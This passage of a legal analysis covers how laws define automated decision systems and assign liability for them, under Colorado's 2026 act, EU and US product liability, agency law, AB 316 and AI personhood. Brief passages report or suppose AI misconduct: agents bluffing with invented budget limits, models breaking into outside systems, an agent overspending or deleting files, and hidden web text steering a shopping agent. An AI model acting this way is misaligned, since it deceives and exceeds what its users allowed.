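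Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that President Trump attacked it as "excessive State regulation" in a December 2025 executive order, and that a large AI developer challenged it in federal court in April 2026 with the Justice Department's support. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, about two months before the law was due to start. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis approved a replacement that applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

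The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "artificial intelligence system". The bill covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information that helps someone make a decision about an individual, if the technology "materially influences" the decision. To do so, its output must be a non-trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

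The new act covers more kinds of technology than the old law but apparently requires more influence on the decision. It can cover a formula that a person wrote, whereas the old law required AI. It exempts spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a spreadsheet like Idaho's would not be exempt if officials simply applied its results. The old law's influence test was met if an output could have changed the decision, but the new act requires that the output did affect the outcome.

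It is unclear how much this narrows the act. Suppose a lender's software recommends refusal, and the loan officer would have refused anyway because the applicant has no income. On a strict reading, the recommendation did not affect the outcome. But the text treats scoring and recommending as ways of affecting it, and a change in how the decision is made seems to be enough. The attorney general may adopt presumptions, examples and "objective indicators" to clarify the phrase. For example, a presumption that a score affects any decision-maker who saw it beforehand would bring the act back close to the old test.

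Human review also has a different function in Colorado than under California's privacy rule. Adding a reviewer takes a decision outside the act only if the system's output no longer has a material influence on it, so a company has less reason to pretend that a reviewer makes the decision. Instead, a person can request review after a bad outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, have enough information to understand the output, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

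The act leaves a gap by excluding tools that a person uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review. A summary of a clerk's year that omits the hardest claims the clerk handled could influence a manager as much as a low score, and it would contain no number for anyone to question.

### Dockworkers and "fully automated" equipment

Unions have also negotiated definitions of this kind. On the US East and Gulf Coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and port operators. Their *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* (2018) banned "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, which it defined as machinery "devoid of human interaction". It allowed semi-automated equipment once both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections.

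In June 2024 the union suspended talks on the next contract over an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Suspends Talks, Warns of "Little Faith" in Reaching Deal On Time* reported that APM Terminals, a Maersk company, was using the gate to process trucks without ILA labor, which the union called "a clear violation". But according to FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?*, the gate had reportedly been there since 2008, and ILA members checked its work by hand. If so, the gate was semi-automated, and the dispute should have been about whether the union had approved it.

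The two sides were partly arguing about different things. "Devoid of human interaction" covers only systems with no human involvement at all, so one person checking a screen takes a system outside the definition. On a very literal reading, so does the truck driver who pulls up to the gate. The ILA objected to the absence of its own members, whereas a privacy law calls for human involvement to protect whoever the decision affects. Having one checker for ten gates would escape the ban but still mean far fewer jobs.

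The current agreement, USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* (2024), runs to 2030 and keeps the definition but limits the equipment ban to "container handling equipment". The US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) classes automated gates as "process automation", separate from cargo-handling equipment. Under that classification, the ban would no longer apply even to a gate with nobody checking it.

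The union got its protection from other clauses in the contract, which are much harder to get around with a token person than the definition of "fully automated". An employer can't introduce new technology, however much or little a human does, until the two sides agree on staffing or finish a procedure that can end in binding arbitration. The contract bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, even though a person operates them. For newly installed yard cranes, it specifies the vertical and horizontal movements that the operator must control when loading ships or delivering to trucks.

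### The dismissed clerk

The insurer from the earlier example dismisses one of its twelve remaining clerks because of the agent's score. How each rule's wording applies depends on how the score led to the dismissal letter. The personnel system may have sent the letter automatically when the score fell below 50, or a manager may have signed it after seeing only the score. A manager may also have read a sample of the clerk's files and a supervisor's evaluation, and weighed them with the score. The table assumes that each rule is in force where the clerk works.

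| Wording | Automatic letter | Manager saw only the score | Manager weighed other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | covered | probably covered | probably not covered |
| California privacy rule | covered | covered | not covered |
| Local Law 144, if this were a refused promotion | covered | covered | only if the score counted most |
| SB 947 | forbidden | forbidden | check and notice required if reliance was primary |
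| Colorado, 2024 | covered | covered | covered if the score could have changed the result |
| Colorado, 2026 | covered | covered | covered if the score affected the result |
| Platform Work Directive, if the clerk worked through a platform | forbidden | open to dispute | allowed, with disclosure duties |
| Port contract's "devoid of human interaction" | fully automated | not fully automated | not fully automated |

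Local Law 144 does not cover the clerk's dismissal, because it applies only to hiring and promotion. Colorado's 2026 act deems insurers that are subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms to be in compliance when they practice insurance, but this does not extend to how they treat their employees. The clerk could therefore get an explanation and a review under the act, but the policyholder whose claim the same agent recommended refusing could not. The eight clerks who lost their jobs earlier have to rely mostly on laws about layoff notices.

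Under most of these rules, the clerk's legal position depends on what the manager read before signing, which the clerk cannot know. SB 947 tries to solve this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause begins by referring to systems used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act uses "disciplinary or termination". "Deactivation", which usually means closing a gig worker's account, appears to be left over from an earlier version of the bill. A court would probably read the clause to include dismissals, because the same sentence ends with "termination decision", but an employer's lawyer could argue that the clerk still has to prove how the manager decided.

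## Treating the system as a product

Under product liability law, an injured person has to find out much less than the dismissed clerk would. They have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. They don't have to show how autonomous the product was, what its supervisor read before signing, or that anybody was careless. A duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness is called strict liability.

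The main argument for applying product liability to AI is that an injured person usually can't reconstruct how the system was trained or why it acted as it did, while the firm that built it at least has the records. The firm can also include the cost of accidents in its price. Arguing that the system acted on its own doesn't help the firm, because a product that does dangerous things nobody planned is, if anything, more likely to be defective. California has separately abolished that defense by statute (AB 316). Courts don't need to define AI, because the same test applies to a neural network as to a kettle, but they do need to decide whether the system is a product, which has been the main difficulty for software.

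Suppose a homeowner's heating controller uses software that learns when the family is out and turns the heat down. One January it lets the house freeze, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins $6,000 of flooring. If the controller were a mechanical thermostat, few lawyers would doubt that product liability law applied.

### What makes a product defective

US law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in one unit, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect is a flaw shared by every unit. The third kind is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions. Copies of a program are identical, so claims about software are nearly always about design or warnings.

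Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in Raine, a suit against OpenAI over its chatbot ChatGPT, make this kind of argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the other, the injured person must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. That is easy to show for the heating controller, since a minimum of 5°C that the software could not override would have cost almost nothing.

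Proving that a safer design was possible is much harder for a large language model, because the injured person would need experts to show that different training or filtering would have prevented the harmful output without spoiling the model for other uses. Weighing the cost of a safer design against its benefit is also close to asking whether the maker was careless. Strict liability for design is therefore less strict than it sounds, and a claimant may save less on evidence than the theory suggests.

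### Why software fell outside

American courts often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The second Restatement lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. The third defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products if people distribute and use them similarly enough, so courts could include software by analogy, but most did not. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the view that software is not a product as the prevailing theory.

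Software that runs on its maker's servers is also harder to treat as a product, because the customer never receives a copy and so seems to be buying a service. Someone harmed by a service, such as accounting, normally has to prove that the provider was careless.

Courts have also refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when they come in a physical object. They rejected product liability claims that blamed violent acts on video games, and one over the printed materials for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. A book can be a defective product because its binding is toxic, but not because its content is harmful. This limit matters more for chatbots than the other two, since a chatbot usually does harm through what it writes.

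### The European directive of 2024

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, whether the user installs it, reaches it over a network or rents it as a service. A firm that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. EU countries may not set stricter or looser rules within the Directive's scope, with a few exceptions.

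Products already on the market by 9 December stay under the old rules. This cutoff may be less clear for AI models, because developers keep updating them. The Directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one, including when the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A chatbot released in October 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if a later update changed its purpose or performance in a way the developer had not foreseen, and altered the risk.

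The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a claims-sorting program is not liable under it, but a firm that builds that program into a commercial product is liable if the program is defective. Supplying software in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial, so the Directive can cover software that users get for free.

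#### Updates and learning

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new Directive keeps this defense but removes it where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. If the heating controller was safe when sold but learned unsafe behaviour in its second winter, a manufacturer that can still update it remains responsible. One recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm.

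Under a defense that could matter a great deal for AI, a manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge, at the time of release or while it still controlled the product, would not have revealed the defect. A developer might raise this defense for a strange failure in a language model. It seems weak for familiar failures, such as invented facts, because developers know these occur even if they can't predict each instance. EU countries may keep existing laws that deny the defense, or deny it for particular types of product.

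#### Proof

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
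- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

Under the second condition, a product that lacks legally required logging would be presumed defective, so the EU AI Act's logging duty may help injured people in court. Courts also presume that a product's defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For a language model, the presumption about complexity may matter more than the inclusion of software in the definition of a product, because without that presumption the claimant would often have a right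 to sue but no affordable way to win.

#### Damage

The Directive covers natural persons only, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, such as the homeowner's floors, unless the person used it exclusively for work; and the destruction of data that the person did not use professionally. A contract cannot exclude this liability, and national law cannot cap it.

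The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against firms that use AI systems built by others. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs these claims.

### Garcia and the line through the chatbot

In February 2024 a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. They argued, among other things, that the app was a service and that product liability law did not apply.

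In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product claims proceed on May 21, 2025. The court quoted the federal definition of AI in a footnote but relied on cases about ordinary apps to decide this point. In one of these, a person hit by a Lyft driver had sued the ride-hailing company. A Florida court found that Lyft's app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, which allegedly distracted the driver, and not any idea the app expressed.

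The judge applied the same division to Character.AI, treating the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, had no reporting mechanism, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. Garcia also complained about the content of the conversations, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide.

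The division is hard to maintain. A character that stammers "Uhm" is expressing something, yet the court treated mannerisms as design. It also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, which a lawyer could argue about nearly any harmful output. But a court that treated everything a chatbot writes as protected content would leave almost nothing for product law to cover. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

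The order came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the line between design and expression.

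### Other cases in 2026

No ruling in 2026 seems to have settled whether a language model is a product. In California, plaintiffs asked to have eight suits against OpenAI handled together, according to the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In May, the National Law Review listed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service among several unsettled threshold questions in these cases, and noted that OpenAI's own filings call it a "software based service". In Florida, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one".

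A California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Negligence requires proof of carelessness and does not depend on whether a platform is a product, although people sometimes cite the verdict as a victory for product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California's courts should treat platform features as products, but describes the courts as still at a crossroads. Lawyers who write practice guides are more confident. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes courts as extending an analysis based on function and design from social media to AI systems, and cites Garcia as confirmation. Garcia is a single unreviewed trial-court order, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that the argument about tangible property no longer succeeds automatically.

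### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could end the dispute by statute. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, as well as state and federal attorneys general, sue in federal court. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "introduced" on August 3, 2026.

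The bill's definition of an AI system is far broader than definitions based on inference. It covers any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, and that uses machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". The insurer's spreadsheet formula that refuses late claims and Robodebt's averaging rule would both qualify. This breadth causes few problems for liability, because a sound spreadsheet has no defect for its maker to be liable for. It causes more problems where the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, because that requirement would cover the makers of many ordinary programs.

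A claimant could win against a developer by showing careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. The fourth route is strict liability for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, under which the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every possible care. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not deny responsibility for a behavior by arguing that nobody designed it.

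Interest in the idea grew in the fall of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley said of AI agents, "they're a product". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. The bill that Hawley had announced the day before does not go that far. It would make AI firms liable for *reckless* design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so such a bill would use the vocabulary of product law while giving up its main advantage for the injured person. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable in both civil and criminal law for hacking by AI agents,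 as *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### The refused claim

The homeowner with the ruined floors now claims the $6,000 from her insurer. The claims agent misreads the date of the flood and recommends refusal, and a clerk accepts the recommendation. If the insurer does not pay, product law would help her with the damage caused by the faulty heating controller, but mostly not with the refusal caused by the faulty claims agent.

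Her loss from the refusal is purely financial, since the agent did not injure her or damage her property. According to the EU Directive's recitals, pure economic loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability. Courts in most US states reach a similar result through the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses mainly to contract law.

The refusal would probably not meet the Directive's definition of a defect either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a recital distinguishes this from fitness for use. A claims agent that misreads dates does its job badly, but that alone does not make it unsafe.

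The table applies the two laws' lists of damage to harms that the insurer's agent might cause. It covers only the kind of harm, and a claimant would still have to prove a defect and causation.

| Harm | EU Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder doesn't receive money the insurer owes | not covered | covered as financial injury |
| Policyholder's illness worsens because the insurer refused to fund treatment | covered | covered |
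| Clerk loses wages after a wrong score | not covered | covered as financial injury |
| Clerk develops a medically recognized depression | covered | probably covered |
| Agent deletes a policyholder's only copy of family photographs | covered, if the loss has a monetary value | probably covered |

There are good reasons for the exclusion. Physical accidents have a limited number of victims, but one flawed credit model can cost millions of people small sums, and a developer could not estimate or insure against the total. People who lose money can also often rely on a contract. But automated decision systems mostly affect money, jobs and benefits. Idaho's Medicaid formula and Robodebt first harmed people's finances, and a claimant under the Directive would have had to show that illness or some other covered damage followed. Current product law fits a robot arm or a car much better than software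 that decides who gets paid.

The AI LEAD Act would fill this gap by counting "financial or reputational injury" as harm. The homeowner would still have to prove the agent was defective, and a single wrong recommendation would not show that, because even a good claims agent makes some mistakes. She might show that a reasonable developer would have made the agent check the date against the plumber's invoice. The clerk's agreement would not necessarily defeat her claim, since the bill lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances unless other causes were *solely* responsible.

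She would then be suing the developer, a firm she has never dealt with. Under the bill, a deployer is generally liable for harm only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The insurer did neither, so it would be liable in the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer was before the court and able to pay, the court would have to release the insurer from the suit on request. An insurer that had built the agent itself would count as the developer under the bill and as the manufacturer under the EU Directive.

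That result is odd for a refused insurance claim, because the insurer promised to pay for flood damage, chose to let a software agent advise on whether to pay, and still has the $6,000. The homeowner's simplest course is to sue the insurer on the policy. She would have to prove that the flood was covered, but not that the agent was defective.

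## Treating the system as an instrument or agent of its user

If an insurer refuses a homeowner's claim on its software's recommendation, the refusal is legally the insurer's own act, so the insurer can't use the recommendation as a defense when she sues on her policy. Contract law and agency law extend this idea to other situations by treating a system's actions as its user's.

The word "agent" has three meanings here. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal, as when a lawyer signs a settlement for a client. In US contract law, an electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each act. An AI agent is a kind of software, such as the insurer's claims system. That system is probably also an electronic agent when it pays a $300 claim on its own, but it has no legal principal, because both sides must agree to an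 agency relationship and software can't agree to anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes legal scholars for applying a "duck test", under which software that looks and acts like an agent becomes one in law.

The best argument for treating a system's acts as its user's acts is that nobody has to measure how autonomous the system is. A court needs to know only who used it and what they let it do. The same rule works for a spreadsheet, a chatbot and an AI agent, so it doesn't go out of date, and a firm can't escape it by buying a more autonomous system. It also places liability on the party that chose the system, profits from it and can limit what it may spend or promise.

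### Electronic agents in contract law

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000 so that nobody could void a contract merely because it was electronic. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent in almost the same words. The federal definition, printed in Justia's *§7006. Definitions* (2021), has five parts:

- "A computer program or an electronic or other automated means" names no technique, so it covers a vending machine as well as a language model.
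- "Used independently" implies that somebody uses the program. The program is not itself a party to the contract.
- "To initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances" covers both placing an order and accepting one.
- "In whole or in part" includes processes in which a person does some of the steps.
- "Without review or action by an individual" refers only to the moment when the program acts. A person who wrote the instructions last week or checks the log tomorrow makes no difference.

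An AI agent that finds a supplier, negotiates a price and pays overnight meets all five parts of UETA's definition, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also considers the definition broad enough for modern agents. In their official comments, UETA's drafters assumed that programs followed fixed instructions, but they invited courts to read the definition more broadly if AI produced programs that could learn and act autonomously.

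If the agent waits for the user to click "confirm" before it pays, the purchase probably falls outside the definition. This changes very little, because the user has then made the contract directly. Adding a human reviewer can remove a duty under several of the privacy and employment rules, but in contract law the user owes the money either way, so nobody gains by adding a token reviewer.

Under E-SIGN, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable, so courts have to look to other law.

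### A purchase nobody wanted

Suppose the homeowner uses an AI shopping agent to buy a replacement for her ruined oak floor. She gives it access to her account with a flooring supplier, where she has saved a credit card. The agent orders $9,000 of marble tile, cut to size and not returnable.

Under agency law, a court would first consider the agent's actual authority, meaning what the user's instructions allowed. If she told the agent to replace the floor and pick something nice, she must pay for tile she dislikes, as she would if she had given an interior designer the same instructions. If she set a limit of $6,000, the agent had no actual authority to spend $9,000.

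The supplier could then rely on apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to act. The supplier saw an ordinary order from her account, paid for with her card, and knew nothing about the limit. A court could well make her pay, although giving software a password is not quite the same as presenting it to a supplier as her representative. Her position would be much stronger if the supplier's website had contained hidden text telling visiting agents to choose the most expensive tile, because the supplier could hardly claim that it reasonably relied on an order it had tricked the agent into placing.

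UETA's rule about mistakes probably wouldn't help her. It lets an individual undo some mistaken orders that the individual made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent, but here her own agent made the mistake.

These answers depend on what the consumer told the shopping agent and what the supplier could see, which the chat log and order record should show. The agent's degree of autonomy does not affect them. The drawback is that a consumer may have to pay for an error she could not have predicted. She could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but product liability law mostly excludes purely financial losses.

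Treating the agent's acts as the user's also doesn't settle what the agent is allowed to do. Baker McKenzie describes a large online marketplace's suit against the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, a federal court rejected the argument that a customer's right to log in covers an agent acting as the customer's instrument. The court issued an injunction against the agent, but the injunction was on hold during an appeal when the firm wrote in 2026.

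### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt flew at full fare, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

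In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim, for which people often cite the case, was his description of the airline's argument. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

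Rivers had no information about what kind of software the chatbot was, and he didn't need any, because his reasoning would apply equally to a scripted menu. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, so Rivers had to find both that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's statements and that it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. An airline that could prove thorough testing might have won. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

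### When the vendor is the agent

Air Canada was sued over a system it used, whereas Workday was sued over software it sells to employers for collecting and screening job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

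Federal discrimination laws apply to an "employer" and define the word to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead. She held that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this.

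Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes between delegating a task to software and delegating it to a person who reads résumés. Such a distinction would let an employer avoid the law by replacing an outside recruiter with a program.

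The agent in this ruling is Workday, a company that can own property and be sued, and the software is its tool. The ruling therefore doesn't depend on whether software itself can legally be an agent. The software's role in the decision still matters, because Judge Lin relied on the allegation that Workday's tools did more than apply the employers' own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor would probably not be an agent if its filter rejected everyone without a driver's license because the employer had selected that requirement.

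No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. She reasoned that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, so the claim doesn't depend on the liability of Workday's customers, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026).

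On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. Workday also said that the plaintiffs described the same results at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. The first argument is serious because the 2024 ruling rests on delegation, which is a fact about each employer. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

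### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a 2025 analysis of the bill that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The state's labor federation supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*).

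The law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it creates no new liability. An injured person still has to prove their case, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A defendant could use foreseeability to bring back the barred argument. Suppose an insurer's AI claims agent deletes a customer's medical file while tidying its records. The insurer may not argue that the agent did it on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable insurer could have foreseen the deletion. When an autonomous system does something surprising, those two arguments are nearly the same, and judges will have to find a way to separate them.

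The law firm Baker Botts writes in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the defense was always legally questionable. If so, AB 316 mainly saves injured people the cost of arguing against it. The law uses California's usual definition of AI, so it doesn't apply to simple formulas, but few defendants would claim that a formula acted autonomously.

### Does autonomy leave a gap in responsibility?

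*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a paper from CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, argues that autonomy alone leaves no gap in civil responsibility. Gervais and Nay point out that courts assign acts and intentions without looking into anyone's mind. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his conduct reasonably looked serious to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Under agency law, a principal who gives broad instructions bears the risk of how the agent carries them out. On this view, the user of a more autonomous system bears more of the risk, because the user chose to hand over the discretion.

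Gervais and Nay also simulated 100 software license negotiations between two AI agents. The agents bluffed, for example by inventing budget ceilings that were not in their instructions. A principal is generally responsible for misrepresentations an agent makes within the scope of its authority, and Gervais and Nay treat the bluffing as a predictable result of delegating a negotiation to AI. The experiment is only modest evidence about real business, because another AI system ran it and did the preliminary evaluation. The legal argument depends little on the experiment, because a principal is responsible for how an agent uses delegated discretion even when nobody predicted the result.

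The paper's claim is weaker for crime. If a trading system comes up with market manipulation by itself, there may be no person who intended it, so Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy it. They also propose five factors for deciding when to treat a system's conduct as intentional. The first is the system's autonomy and initiative, so autonomy still has to be measured for some purposes. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the factors are not yet part of any recognized legal test.

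The main objection to the agency analogy is that a human agent can be sued and software cannot. An employee who defrauds a customer is personally liable along with the employer. A human agent who exceeds their authority generally has to compensate the other side if the principal doesn't have to pay. If a court decided that the homeowner need not pay for the marble tile, the supplier could recover its loss from a human designer who had placed the order, but not from a program. The threat of a lawsuit also gives human agents a reason to be careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a legal person's duty means little if nobody can enforce it against that person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's conclusion that agency law's mechanisms have no simple equivalents for AI agents.

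An injured person can't sue the software itself, but this usually has little effect on compensation. When a human employee causes the injury, people usually sue the employer, because few employees could pay a large award. The difference matters more when the software exceeded what its user authorized, and most when there is no user to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. Agency law can't assign that system's acts to a principal, because the system has none.

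### Electronic persons

One proposal for such cases is to make the system a legal person, an entity that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares ownerless AI agents with ships, which authorities can arrest and claimants can sue directly under maritime law. A court could treat an AI agent's funds in the same way, which makes this the most persuasive case for personhood, though a narrow one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of entity, the "A-corp", partly to make it possible to identify which AI agent did something. It also argues that penalties can influence software because an agent behaves in ways that tend to bring about its goals, whether or not it feels anything when it fails.

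The best-known proposal for AI personhood came in February 2017, when the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider creating, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for at least "the most sophisticated autonomous robots". *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) explains that some supporters of AI personhood see it as a convenient legal fiction that would close gaps in accountability, while others link it to moral worth. The Parliament's proposal, part of a resolution on civil liability, rested on the first reason. The Commission never acted on it, and in October 2020 the Parliament resolved that AI systems have no legal personality.

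Legal personhood for robots would give up the main advantage of attributing their acts to users, because someone would have to decide which robots are sophisticated and autonomous enough to qualify. It also wouldn't provide any money to compensate victims. An insurer could register its AI claims agent as a person, give it $10,000 and tell policyholders to sue it. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" and warn that it could shift blame away from the people in control. A law could require every electronic person to carry insurance, but the insurance would then pay the victims, and a law could just as easily require the user to buy it.

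Existing company law may offer a way around software's lack of legal personhood. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that a limited liability company's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions, so that software could direct a company without new legislation. Gervais and Nay agree that this is lawful in several US states. The company would be the legal person and own the assets, while the software would run it in practice.

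### Laws that exclude AI from "person"

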